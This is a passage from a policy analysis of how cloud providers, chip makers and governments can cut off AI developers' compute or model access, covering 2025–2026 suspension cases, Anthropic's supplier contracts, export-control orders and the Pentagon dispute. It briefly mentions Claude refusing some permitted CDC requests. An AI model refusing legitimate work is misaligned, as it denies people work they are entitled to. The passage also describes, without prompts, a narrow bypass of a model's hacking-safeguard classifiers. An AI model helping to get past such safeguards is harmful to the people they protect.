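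| Microsoft and Nayara Energy, July 2025 | EU sanctions on Nayara, an Indian oil refiner | Microsoft | None, according to Nayara | Four days after the sanctions | Nayara sued; Microsoft restored the service about eight days after stopping it |

Parler's lawsuit against AWS is the main test of these contracts in an American court. Three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend its account late the next night. Parler argued that the contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach. It also accused Amazon of conspiring to protect Twitter, a competitor that also used AWS. Judge Barbara Rothstein declined to order AWS to restore the service while the case went on. She found that the contract allowed AWS to act immediately when a customer was in breach, and that Parler had offered very little evidence of a conspiracy. The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests that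 a customer in breach can't count on a court to restore its service quickly. An AI service that was down for five weeks might not get its users back.

The Israeli case is closer to what a provider would face with a suspect AI workload. In August 2025, *The Guardian* and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of a vast number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company investigated using its own business records, without reading the customer's files, and found evidence supporting parts of the report. In late September it disabled certain storage and AI services for the unit and left the rest of the defense ministry's services running. Microsoft's contract promises this kind of selective freeze, but the company needed journalists to identify the target. According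 to *The Guardian*, the unit moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data center within days of the first article, several weeks before the freeze. Many of Tether's targets also escaped by moving their funds before a freeze, though they had only minutes to do it.

The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Microsoft had cancelled the email account of Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended services to the court, but it referred to a process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both accounts can be true if the court, with Microsoft's involvement, removed one user and kept its own contract. Even if the cut-off was that narrow, it alarmed European governments and strengthened their wish to depend less on American cloud providers.

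The Nayara case shows how far a provider may go when it interprets the law itself. Nayara is an Indian company partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, and only the European Union had sanctioned it. Neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to stop serving it. Nayara's staff lost their email, and the company complained that it had also lost access to its own data under licenses it had paid for in full. Microsoft restored the service after Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, before the court had ruled on the merits. Nayara's lawsuit in its own country worked within days, while Parler's failed, but Nayara had the advantage that nobody accused it of misusing Microsoft's products.

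A provider can also cut off a customer by accident. In 2026 Google Cloud mistakenly suspended Railway, a company that hosts other businesses' software. Suspending a host can also harm its customers, who may have no contract with the cloud company. Google's standard terms require it to lift a suspension once the cause is gone, and usually to explain the reason if the customer asks. But they exclude claims for lost revenue and give no rights to the customer's own customers. A provider that could freeze dangerous AI workloads within minutes would sometimes freeze harmless ones by mistake, and under terms like these the harmless customers would bear most of the losses.

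### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

In May 2026 Anthropic rented all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis with over 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX also makes Grok, a competitor to Anthropic's Claude. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, and either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion.

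That total assumes that neither company leaves early. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, described the deal in late May as a 180-day lease. According to SpaceX's final prospectus, quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), the deal allowed notice only after an initial three months. Those three months plus the 90 days' notice come to about 180 days, which fits Musk's description and was the shortest time for which Anthropic could be sure of the chips. Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the compute back if supply became very tight. He also promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp".

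The companies have since enlarged the deal. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic describes two agreements worth up to $120.5 billion. It will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Neither company can cancel the first agreement before January 2027 or the second before March 2027. After that, either can leave on 90 days' notice, so Cape Fear Advisors estimates that the first agreement could end in early April and the second by the end of May.

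Musk also claimed a right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, but it is unclear whether the contract contains any such condition. The passages the two companies have published mention only the notice period. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June that it did not have to publish the agreements because they were ordinary business contracts on which it did not substantially depend. Rijo's inventory of the contracts attached to Anthropic's prospectus includes none with SpaceX.

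If SpaceX has a right to reclaim the chips because of harm, that right is useful mainly if it works faster than ending the lease. SpaceX can already end the lease without giving a reason, but it must wait for the non-cancelable period to pass and then another 90 days. A faster right could be valuable in an emergency, because three months is a long time to keep supplying a system that is doing serious damage.

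Somebody would then have to judge whether the harm had occurred. If SpaceX did, the judge would be a competitor that has said it may want the chips back, and Musk spent two years calling Anthropic "Misanthropic" before renting to it. A clause that required only a risk of harm might be satisfied from the first day, because Anthropic itself warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Requiring actual harm would avoid that problem, but the clause could not then prevent the first disaster. AWS's standard terms at least require it to determine its grounds "reasonably", which gives a court something to examine. A clause that named an outside expert or a fast arbitration panel to decide would be safer for Anthropic and could still work within days.

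### What Anthropic tells investors about its suppliers

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists at least $389.9 billion in commitments under these contracts to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft. Anthropic owes much of its cloud spending no matter how little its customers use its models, so it can't simply stop paying one provider and switch to another.

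Anthropic's suppliers have more freedom to withdraw, at least from some of the commitments. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the new figures from Anthropic's November amendment to the prospectus. Of about $895 billion in commitments of every kind, $213.8 billion, nearly a quarter, falls under arrangements that someone has a right to terminate or that depend on conditions not yet met, such as a supplier's ability to raise money, find a site or get regulatory approval. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of this sum after September 2027. The figure does not separate the suppliers' rights to terminate from Anthropic's own, so it doesn't show how much the suppliers are free to withdraw.

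The new risk warning is about financing rather than misconduct. Some of Anthropic's suppliers rely on loans to buy chips, and if lenders pull back, the capacity may arrive late, cost more or never arrive. In addition, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a specialist AI cloud, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building. A lender that refuses to finance a data center can deny compute to an AI developer it has never dealt with, for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

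Anthropic also discloses that it bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, equal to about half of its $9.9 billion compute and infrastructure expense for the quarter. Short-term compute costs significantly more per unit, so its share of the chips was smaller. Anthropic does not name the supplier, but SpaceX earned about $5.03 billion in the same quarter from a single unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. If both sums are for the same machines, the least secure of Anthropic's large contracts would also be among the hardest to replace quickly.

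### Pressure from the chip maker

A cloud company's suppliers can also put pressure on it. In August 2026 a news report claimed that Nvidia had told cloud companies to lease its chips only to customers that Nvidia approved. Nvidia has leverage because it can send its next shipment to somebody else, and a cloud company has good reason to fear losing that shipment during a shortage.

An approval rule would undo much of the protection that developers get from using several providers. A developer that Amazon turns away can try CoreWeave or Oracle, but a refusal by Nvidia would shut it out of every cloud that relies on Nvidia's chips at once. That would leave only providers that have designed their own chips, mainly Google and Amazon, which both compete with independent AI developers. The rule would also give the decision to a company that has no contract with the refused customer, so the customer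 could sue only the cloud company for breach, even though that company was following its supplier's wishes.

A standard cloud contract can make a supplier's decision a lawful reason to cut off a customer. AWS, for example, can end an agreement immediately if a partner that supplies "software or other technology" changes the terms on which AWS may provide it. AWS probably wrote the clause with software licenses in mind, and a court might not apply it to a chip maker's opinion of a customer.

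Nvidia could have a legitimate reason for approving customers. Export rules forbid it to supply certain buyers, and a cloud company that rents to one of them may cause trouble for Nvidia as well. But Nvidia could also use its list of approved customers to favor firms it has invested in, or to punish those that buy chips from its rivals. Outsiders could tell which it was doing only if Nvidia published its criteria and told rejected customers which one they had failed.

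### Would a provider use the power against a rival?

The worry about competition is strongest for Anthropic, whose suppliers are involved in almost every part of its business. Google sells it compute, owns shares in it and competes with it. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Amazon's financing also depends on milestones. Broadcom, which helps Google design chips, will accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic in place of cash rent for leased chips. The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". A supplier with that many ties can put pressure on a developer without restricting its compute.

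These suppliers' influence comes mostly from the chips and money they have yet to deliver. Their ownership stakes give them little formal control. Rijo reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12 percent, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners," that generally carries no votes.

Owning shares in a company also gives a supplier a reason not to harm it. If Google shut off Anthropic's compute, it would lose a huge customer and reduce the value of its own stake. A bank or hospital would also hesitate to run its systems with a cloud company that had switched off one of its own competitors. These losses seem large enough to make an open, sudden cut-off by Amazon or Google unlikely, unless the law required it or the developer had done something serious.

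While chips are scarce, the prospect of losing rent is a weak deterrent to SpaceX cutting off Anthropic. SpaceX told its regulator that the capacity it rents to Anthropic "would easily be redeployed to other customers", given the shortage, or used for its own models. SpaceX had an interest in saying so, because the argument helped it avoid publishing the contracts. Finding new tenants might be harder than it claimed, since the customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic accounted for 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue by the third quarter.

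Developers try to protect themselves by using several suppliers, but this has limits. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks it gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller company has, but points out that capacity under contract may still lack power, permits or working machines. If Anthropic lost one supplier, it might have to ration its service for months while it waited for replacements, and its rivals would gain customers in the meantime.

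A provider is therefore more likely to abuse its power over a large customer by threatening to end the contract, or refusing to renew it, than by cutting the customer off. A provider that can end a lease on 90 days' notice can demand a higher price or better terms, and nobody outside the two companies will know why the customer agreed. The growth of the SpaceX lease from $1.25 billion to $3.1 billion a month is not evidence of this, because the capacity grew too. Small developers are more exposed to an outright cut-off. They are on standard terms, their fees make little difference to the provider's revenue, and they may have neither a second supplier nor the money for a lawsuit. In the cases above, no provider gave up a customer that supplied much of its revenue.

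## When a government cuts off one named developer

In 2026 the US government acted twice against a single AI developer, Anthropic. First, the defense secretary told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic, which could have cut off the company's compute because its main cloud suppliers also work for the military. Then in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its models, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone for almost three weeks. That order did not affect its compute.

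### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same model, which is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), only a few trusted partners got Mythos 5, for defensive work, while the public got Fable 5 with extra safeguards. The safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

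Security officials were uneasy before Fable 5 came out, and the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the government had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China.

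Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the bypass and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

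Accounts of what happened the next day conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national could use either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

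The order let Americans keep using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that checking people as they logged in would not have been enough, because other companies had built Anthropic's models into internal tools and automated agents that their foreign employees might use.

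Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The department dropped the license requirement for both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July and to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds afterwards.

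### The dispute over the bypass

The government never published the order or its reasons. The fullest public defense came from David Sacks, a White House adviser. Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports his account. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials then asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the same bypass, but it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic says the White House never raised this with the company.

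Anthropic set out its objections the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick's letter gave no specifics about the security concern, and the government had presented its evidence only verbally. As far as Anthropic could tell, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic called this a narrow bypass. A universal bypass would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, and no tester had found one for Fable 5. Every developer's safeguards probably have narrow bypasses, so Anthropic argued that recalling models on that basis would halt nearly all new releases.

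Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders would ask.

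These tests are Anthropic's own, but they are fairly strong evidence that the reported technique gave foreigners nothing they couldn't get from a Chinese model. They are weaker evidence about what a persistent attacker might have achieved by building on it, and officials with a day to decide could reasonably worry about that. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's experts thought well of the safeguards that Lutnick had treated as inadequate.

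Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. This supports Sacks on one point, since a fix was possible. But nobody could have trained and tested it in 90 minutes, so Anthropic could only meet the deadline by taking the models down. It could have paused them voluntarily while it worked on the fix. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that this would have prevented the order, and blamed Anthropic's "lack of seriousness". A voluntary pause would have affected users in much the same way, though it might have been shorter.

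### Amazon's part

Amazon's warning led to the shutdown of Anthropic's newest product within about a day, even though Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Jassy may not have intended the shutdown. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether he expected export controls, and a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. Companies should also be free to report security flaws they find in products used by millions.

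Still, a provider's warning to the government can get a customer cut off, and no cloud contract covers that. Amazon didn't have to suspend an account, give notice or show that Anthropic had broken its terms. A provider that wanted to hurt a competitor could send officials an exaggerated report, and the competitor might learn of it only when the government called. Officials can guard against this by having their own experts check the report and by showing it to the developer before they act. On the night of 12 June, Anthropic was still unsure what had prompted the order, writing that it had reviewed a report "that we believe is the basis" of it.

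### What Anthropic lost and what it kept

The June order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, but the company kept its compute and its other models stayed available. It lost the two models' customers for almost three weeks, and its foreign employees could not use its best model in their work for two weeks.

Most of the harm fell on users in friendly countries. Anthropic already barred access from China, so the order mainly forced it to exclude users in allied countries and foreigners living in the United States. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe concluded that others can unplug any infrastructure they control.

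An order to a cloud company to restrict compute by nationality would run into the same difficulty. A cloud company knows which businesses rent its machines but seldom knows the nationality of their staff, let alone their users. If the government told it to keep foreign nationals off its chips, it would probably have to cut off whole customers, Americans included. A selective cut-off works only if the recipient of the order can check who or what it covers. Lutnick's order named two models, which Anthropic could identify, and its other models kept running. But the order also made access depend on nationality, which Anthropic could not check.

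Anthropic could also restore Fable 5 more easily than a customer whose compute had been frozen might, because it still had its chips. It restored the model within a day of getting permission.

### Whether the order was legal

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export license for a stated activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that the Commerce Department fairly regularly sends such letters to American suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular buyers in China. The department does not publish the letters, though a public rule often follows. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

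According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the department to require a license for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

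To use these powers against Anthropic, the department had to treat an AI model as a controlled item and its use over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown considers both steps new.

Export controls apply to goods, software and "technology", which the statute defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. Drawings of a jet engine qualify, for example, because a manufacturer needs them to build the engine. The letter did not identify anything for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. The previous administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, controlled a model's weights but not the model as a service. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, when no one was writing rules for this kind of AI.

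Treating access as an export is even harder to reconcile with the department's past position. People who use Fable 5 send text to a server and get text back, but never receive the weights. The department's export-control bureau said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export as long as the provider transfers no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions since, and the bureau still had them on its website at the end of June 2026. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the bureau has none now.

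The regulation on military intelligence also fits the order badly, because it concerns particular countries, while the order applied to a Canadian as much as to a Chinese officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the bureau some factual basis to fear misuse by foreign spies, but finds no precedent for imposing a worldwide license requirement on that basis. Section 4817 is probably the department's better argument, since Congress wrote it with new technologies in mind. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as speech.

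The argument matters for compute because renting a chip is also remote access. A foreign company that rents a chip in Texas never takes possession of it, just as a Fable user never takes possession of the weights. If letting a foreigner use a model is an export, letting one use a chip may be too, and the department could send a private letter to any American cloud company about any foreign customer. The department later took the more conventional course for Chinese customers, issuing a rule in November 2026.

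A court might have settled the question if the order had lasted longer. Legion LegalTech, a US litigation-software start-up with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) and Mayer Brown report. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model, and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Legion dropped the suit once access returned. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said every company that builds on American AI faces the same threat until there are clear rules.

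The next company to get such a letter will know no more than Anthropic did about whether it is legal. The company may also prefer not to challenge it in court, because a lawsuit takes months, the department can end the order before a judge rules, and a developer that sues will still need the government's goodwill for its next model.

Other developers adjusted their releases in response, without receiving letters of their own. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the release as GPT-5.6. An official had already told Axios that any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, and another person described the result as "a de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic promised the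 government early access to its most capable models, along with staff and compute for testing them. It also says it wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a process set out in statute.

### The Pentagon's pressure on contractors

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

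Judge Rita Lin describes what happened next in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department or anyone affiliated with it. Or he might declare Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. A company could hardly be both a danger to the military and indispensable to it, and Lin later treated the contradiction as evidence against the government. Her account of the meeting includes no threat to use export controls. Those came from a different department in June, and Sacks denied that they were related to the Pentagon dispute.

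Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced on social media that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". In letters dated 3 March, he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) calls this the first such designation of an American company.

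| Measure | What it forbade | Could it stop a cloud company from renting chips to Anthropic? | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement of 27 February | Any commercial activity with Anthropic by military contractors, suppliers or partners | Yes, on its plain words | Unlawful, under a ruling of 27 August |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. section 3252 | Supplying Anthropic's products for the Pentagon's national security systems | No | Unlawful, under the same ruling |
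| Designation under 41 U.S.C. section 4713 | Supplying Anthropic's products in the Pentagon purchases it covers | Apparently not | Upheld on 25 September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The formal designations limit what the Pentagon buys. The Justice Department told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude commercially and in work for other agencies, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026). Under the section 3252 designation, they could also use it as a general tool for writing software that ends up in a national security system, as long as Anthropic was not formally a subcontractor. The Pentagon's chief information officer had sent a broader memo in March, telling staff to remove Anthropic's products from all of the department's systems within 180 days and to write the ban into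 all contracts with the defense industry. A contractor that read only that memo would probably have dropped Claude from far more of its work than the Justice Department said was required.

Neither designation appears to affect Anthropic's compute, because both apply to Anthropic as a seller. When Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, it is the buyer, and the rental doesn't put anything Anthropic makes into a Pentagon system. Hegseth's announcement had no such limit. Renting out chips is a commercial activity, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Taken literally, the announcement forced them to choose immediately between the military and Anthropic, which rents nearly all its compute. Using several suppliers would have given Anthropic little protection, since the announcement covered most of them.

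Lin blocked Hegseth's announcement with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and Anthropic's suppliers have since expanded their contracts with the company. SpaceX, another large military contractor, leased Anthropic a data center while the injunction was in force. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid all business with Anthropic, but he never withdrew the announcement.

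The announcement still damaged Anthropic's business. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about staying, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Several law firms suggested that contractors reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. Lin also pointed out that the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could enforce a boycott by quietly giving no more work to firms that ignored it. A cloud company that lost a military contract this way would find it hard to prove the reason.

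### How the courts ruled

On 27 August Lin decided most of the case in Anthropic's favor. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused section 3252, which Congress wrote to deal with sabotage by an adversary.

The government had first justified the designation by arguing that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it can't do either, because it has no access to Claude once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems. It also can't see what users ask. Updating Claude means installing a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first. The government offered no contrary evidence and instead cited the risk that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" model in future. For this version of Claude, only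 whoever runs the machines can cut off the user.

Lin's ruling on notice is also relevant to freezing compute. She accepted that the government may sometimes act first and hear the other side later, as when it freezes the assets of a suspected terrorist group that might move its money if warned. A customer that could copy its weights to another provider overnight presents a similar risk, so a government could make a good case for freezing its compute without notice. Anthropic presented no such risk in the Pentagon dispute, and Lin held that the government should have shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. The June order falls somewhere between these cases. Anthropic was not going to hide Fable 5, but if hackers were already using the bypass, each day of argument would have given them more time.

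The appeals court in Washington, by contrast, left the section 4713 designation in place. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought the Pentagon's decision reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

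Katsas may have been thinking of a model refusing a task, which is a different problem from a company shutting the model off. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. But the Pentagon could have addressed the risk of refusals by testing the model or buying another one, and Anthropic had offered to help with the transition.

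The two courts applied different statutes, but they also disagreed about whether the government was punishing Anthropic for its opinions. The appeals court seems to have trusted the defense secretary's judgment much more than Lin did. If both rulings stand, a defense secretary can exclude a developer from military work after a dispute over contract terms, but cannot order cloud companies to drop the developer.

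On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not ruled by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

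## Barring a whole class of customers from compute

The June order and the Pentagon's announcement each named one company. A government can also cut off a whole class of customers based on where they come from, without naming or accusing any of them. The United States took a step toward this on 19 November 2026, when it began to require licenses for advanced chips bound for data centers abroad that rent large amounts of compute to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

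### Why export controls left renting open

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In November 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, extended the license requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they take delivery. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) reports that BIS repeated this in guidance on 31 May 2026, because the withdrawal of a later rule had left the point unclear. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore couldn't buy a rack of Nvidia chips without a license, but it could rent the same rack from a Malaysian company.

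The gap came from the bureau's old position that remote use is not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces that position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that its rules did not cover computing capacity supplied through a cloud. The opinion seemed harmless because hardly anyone trained large AI models on rented chips then.

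An AI developer can train a model on chips it doesn't own. A Chinese company can send its data to a Malaysian data center, train a model there for three months and bring the weights home as a file. No chip enters China, but the company can then run the model on whatever chips it has. INF Tech's use of 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia shows how large such rentals could be. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the suspicion that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company, sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

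### Earlier attempts to close the gap

The first attempt to control foreign cloud customers was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers to attack American targets and were hard for investigators to identify. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers. The order also created "special measures", which let the department forbid these companies to open or keep accounts for a named foreigner or for customers in a named country, or attach conditions to the accounts.

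The Biden administration published a draft rule in January 2024 to put the order into effect. It would have required know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and reports on foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. To act against a whole country, the Commerce secretary would have needed reasonable grounds to think that a significant number of people there were using or reselling American cloud services for hacking.

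The special measures came closer to a direct power to freeze compute than the later proposals did, because they could have covered existing accounts. But they would have applied only to US cloud companies and their resellers, so a Malaysian company with its own Nvidia chips could have taken on the customers that Amazon turned away. The department had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

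The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to limit the number of chips in foreign data centers. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the bureau's controls on advanced chips and added one on the weights of some closed models. Many countries would have had a chip quota, measured in total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of a chip's power. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* gives the basic quota as 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A country could have doubled its quota by giving the US government certain assurances. The quota would also have capped how much compute Chinese tenants could rent in that country. Industry and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally repealed the rule in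 November 2026.

Congress has been working on a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control a foreigner's use of a chip over a network much as it controls the chip's shipment. The House of Representatives passed it by a wide margin in January 2026, but it is not yet law. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, listed it as still pending on 4 December.

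### What the November rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. The phrase "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the rule's title or new terms because a presidential order has replaced the phrase with "Super Intelligence".

Part of the rule depends only on location. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that someone will divert them. Shipments to companies with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt, subject to reporting. Amazon can therefore equip a data center in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean competitor can.

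The remote-access part applies to data centers in any foreign country. A company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that will supply customers from the embargoed countries or Macau with more than 12 million TPP of compute. BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule does not ban such rentals outright.

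Whether a license is needed depends on what the company passing the chips on knows. That company may be Nvidia, a server maker, a distributor or the data center's owner. Under US export law, a company counts as knowing something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true or will happen, and deliberately not asking is no excuse. Suppose a Taiwanese server maker sells machines to a Malaysian company, which leases them to a cloud company in Singapore, which rents them to a laboratory in Beijing. The server maker needs a license if it had good reason to expect that the laboratory would use the machines, even though it has no contract with the laboratory. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centers to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

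A customer falls into the class if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of the listed places. ByteDance's office in Singapore counts as Chinese, while a German carmaker's laboratory in Shanghai does not, even if everyone working there is a Chinese citizen. A supplier can check where a customer is headquartered more easily than it can check every user's nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June. But shell companies can hide a parent, and a start-up with no Chinese parent might leave the class by moving its headquarters abroad.

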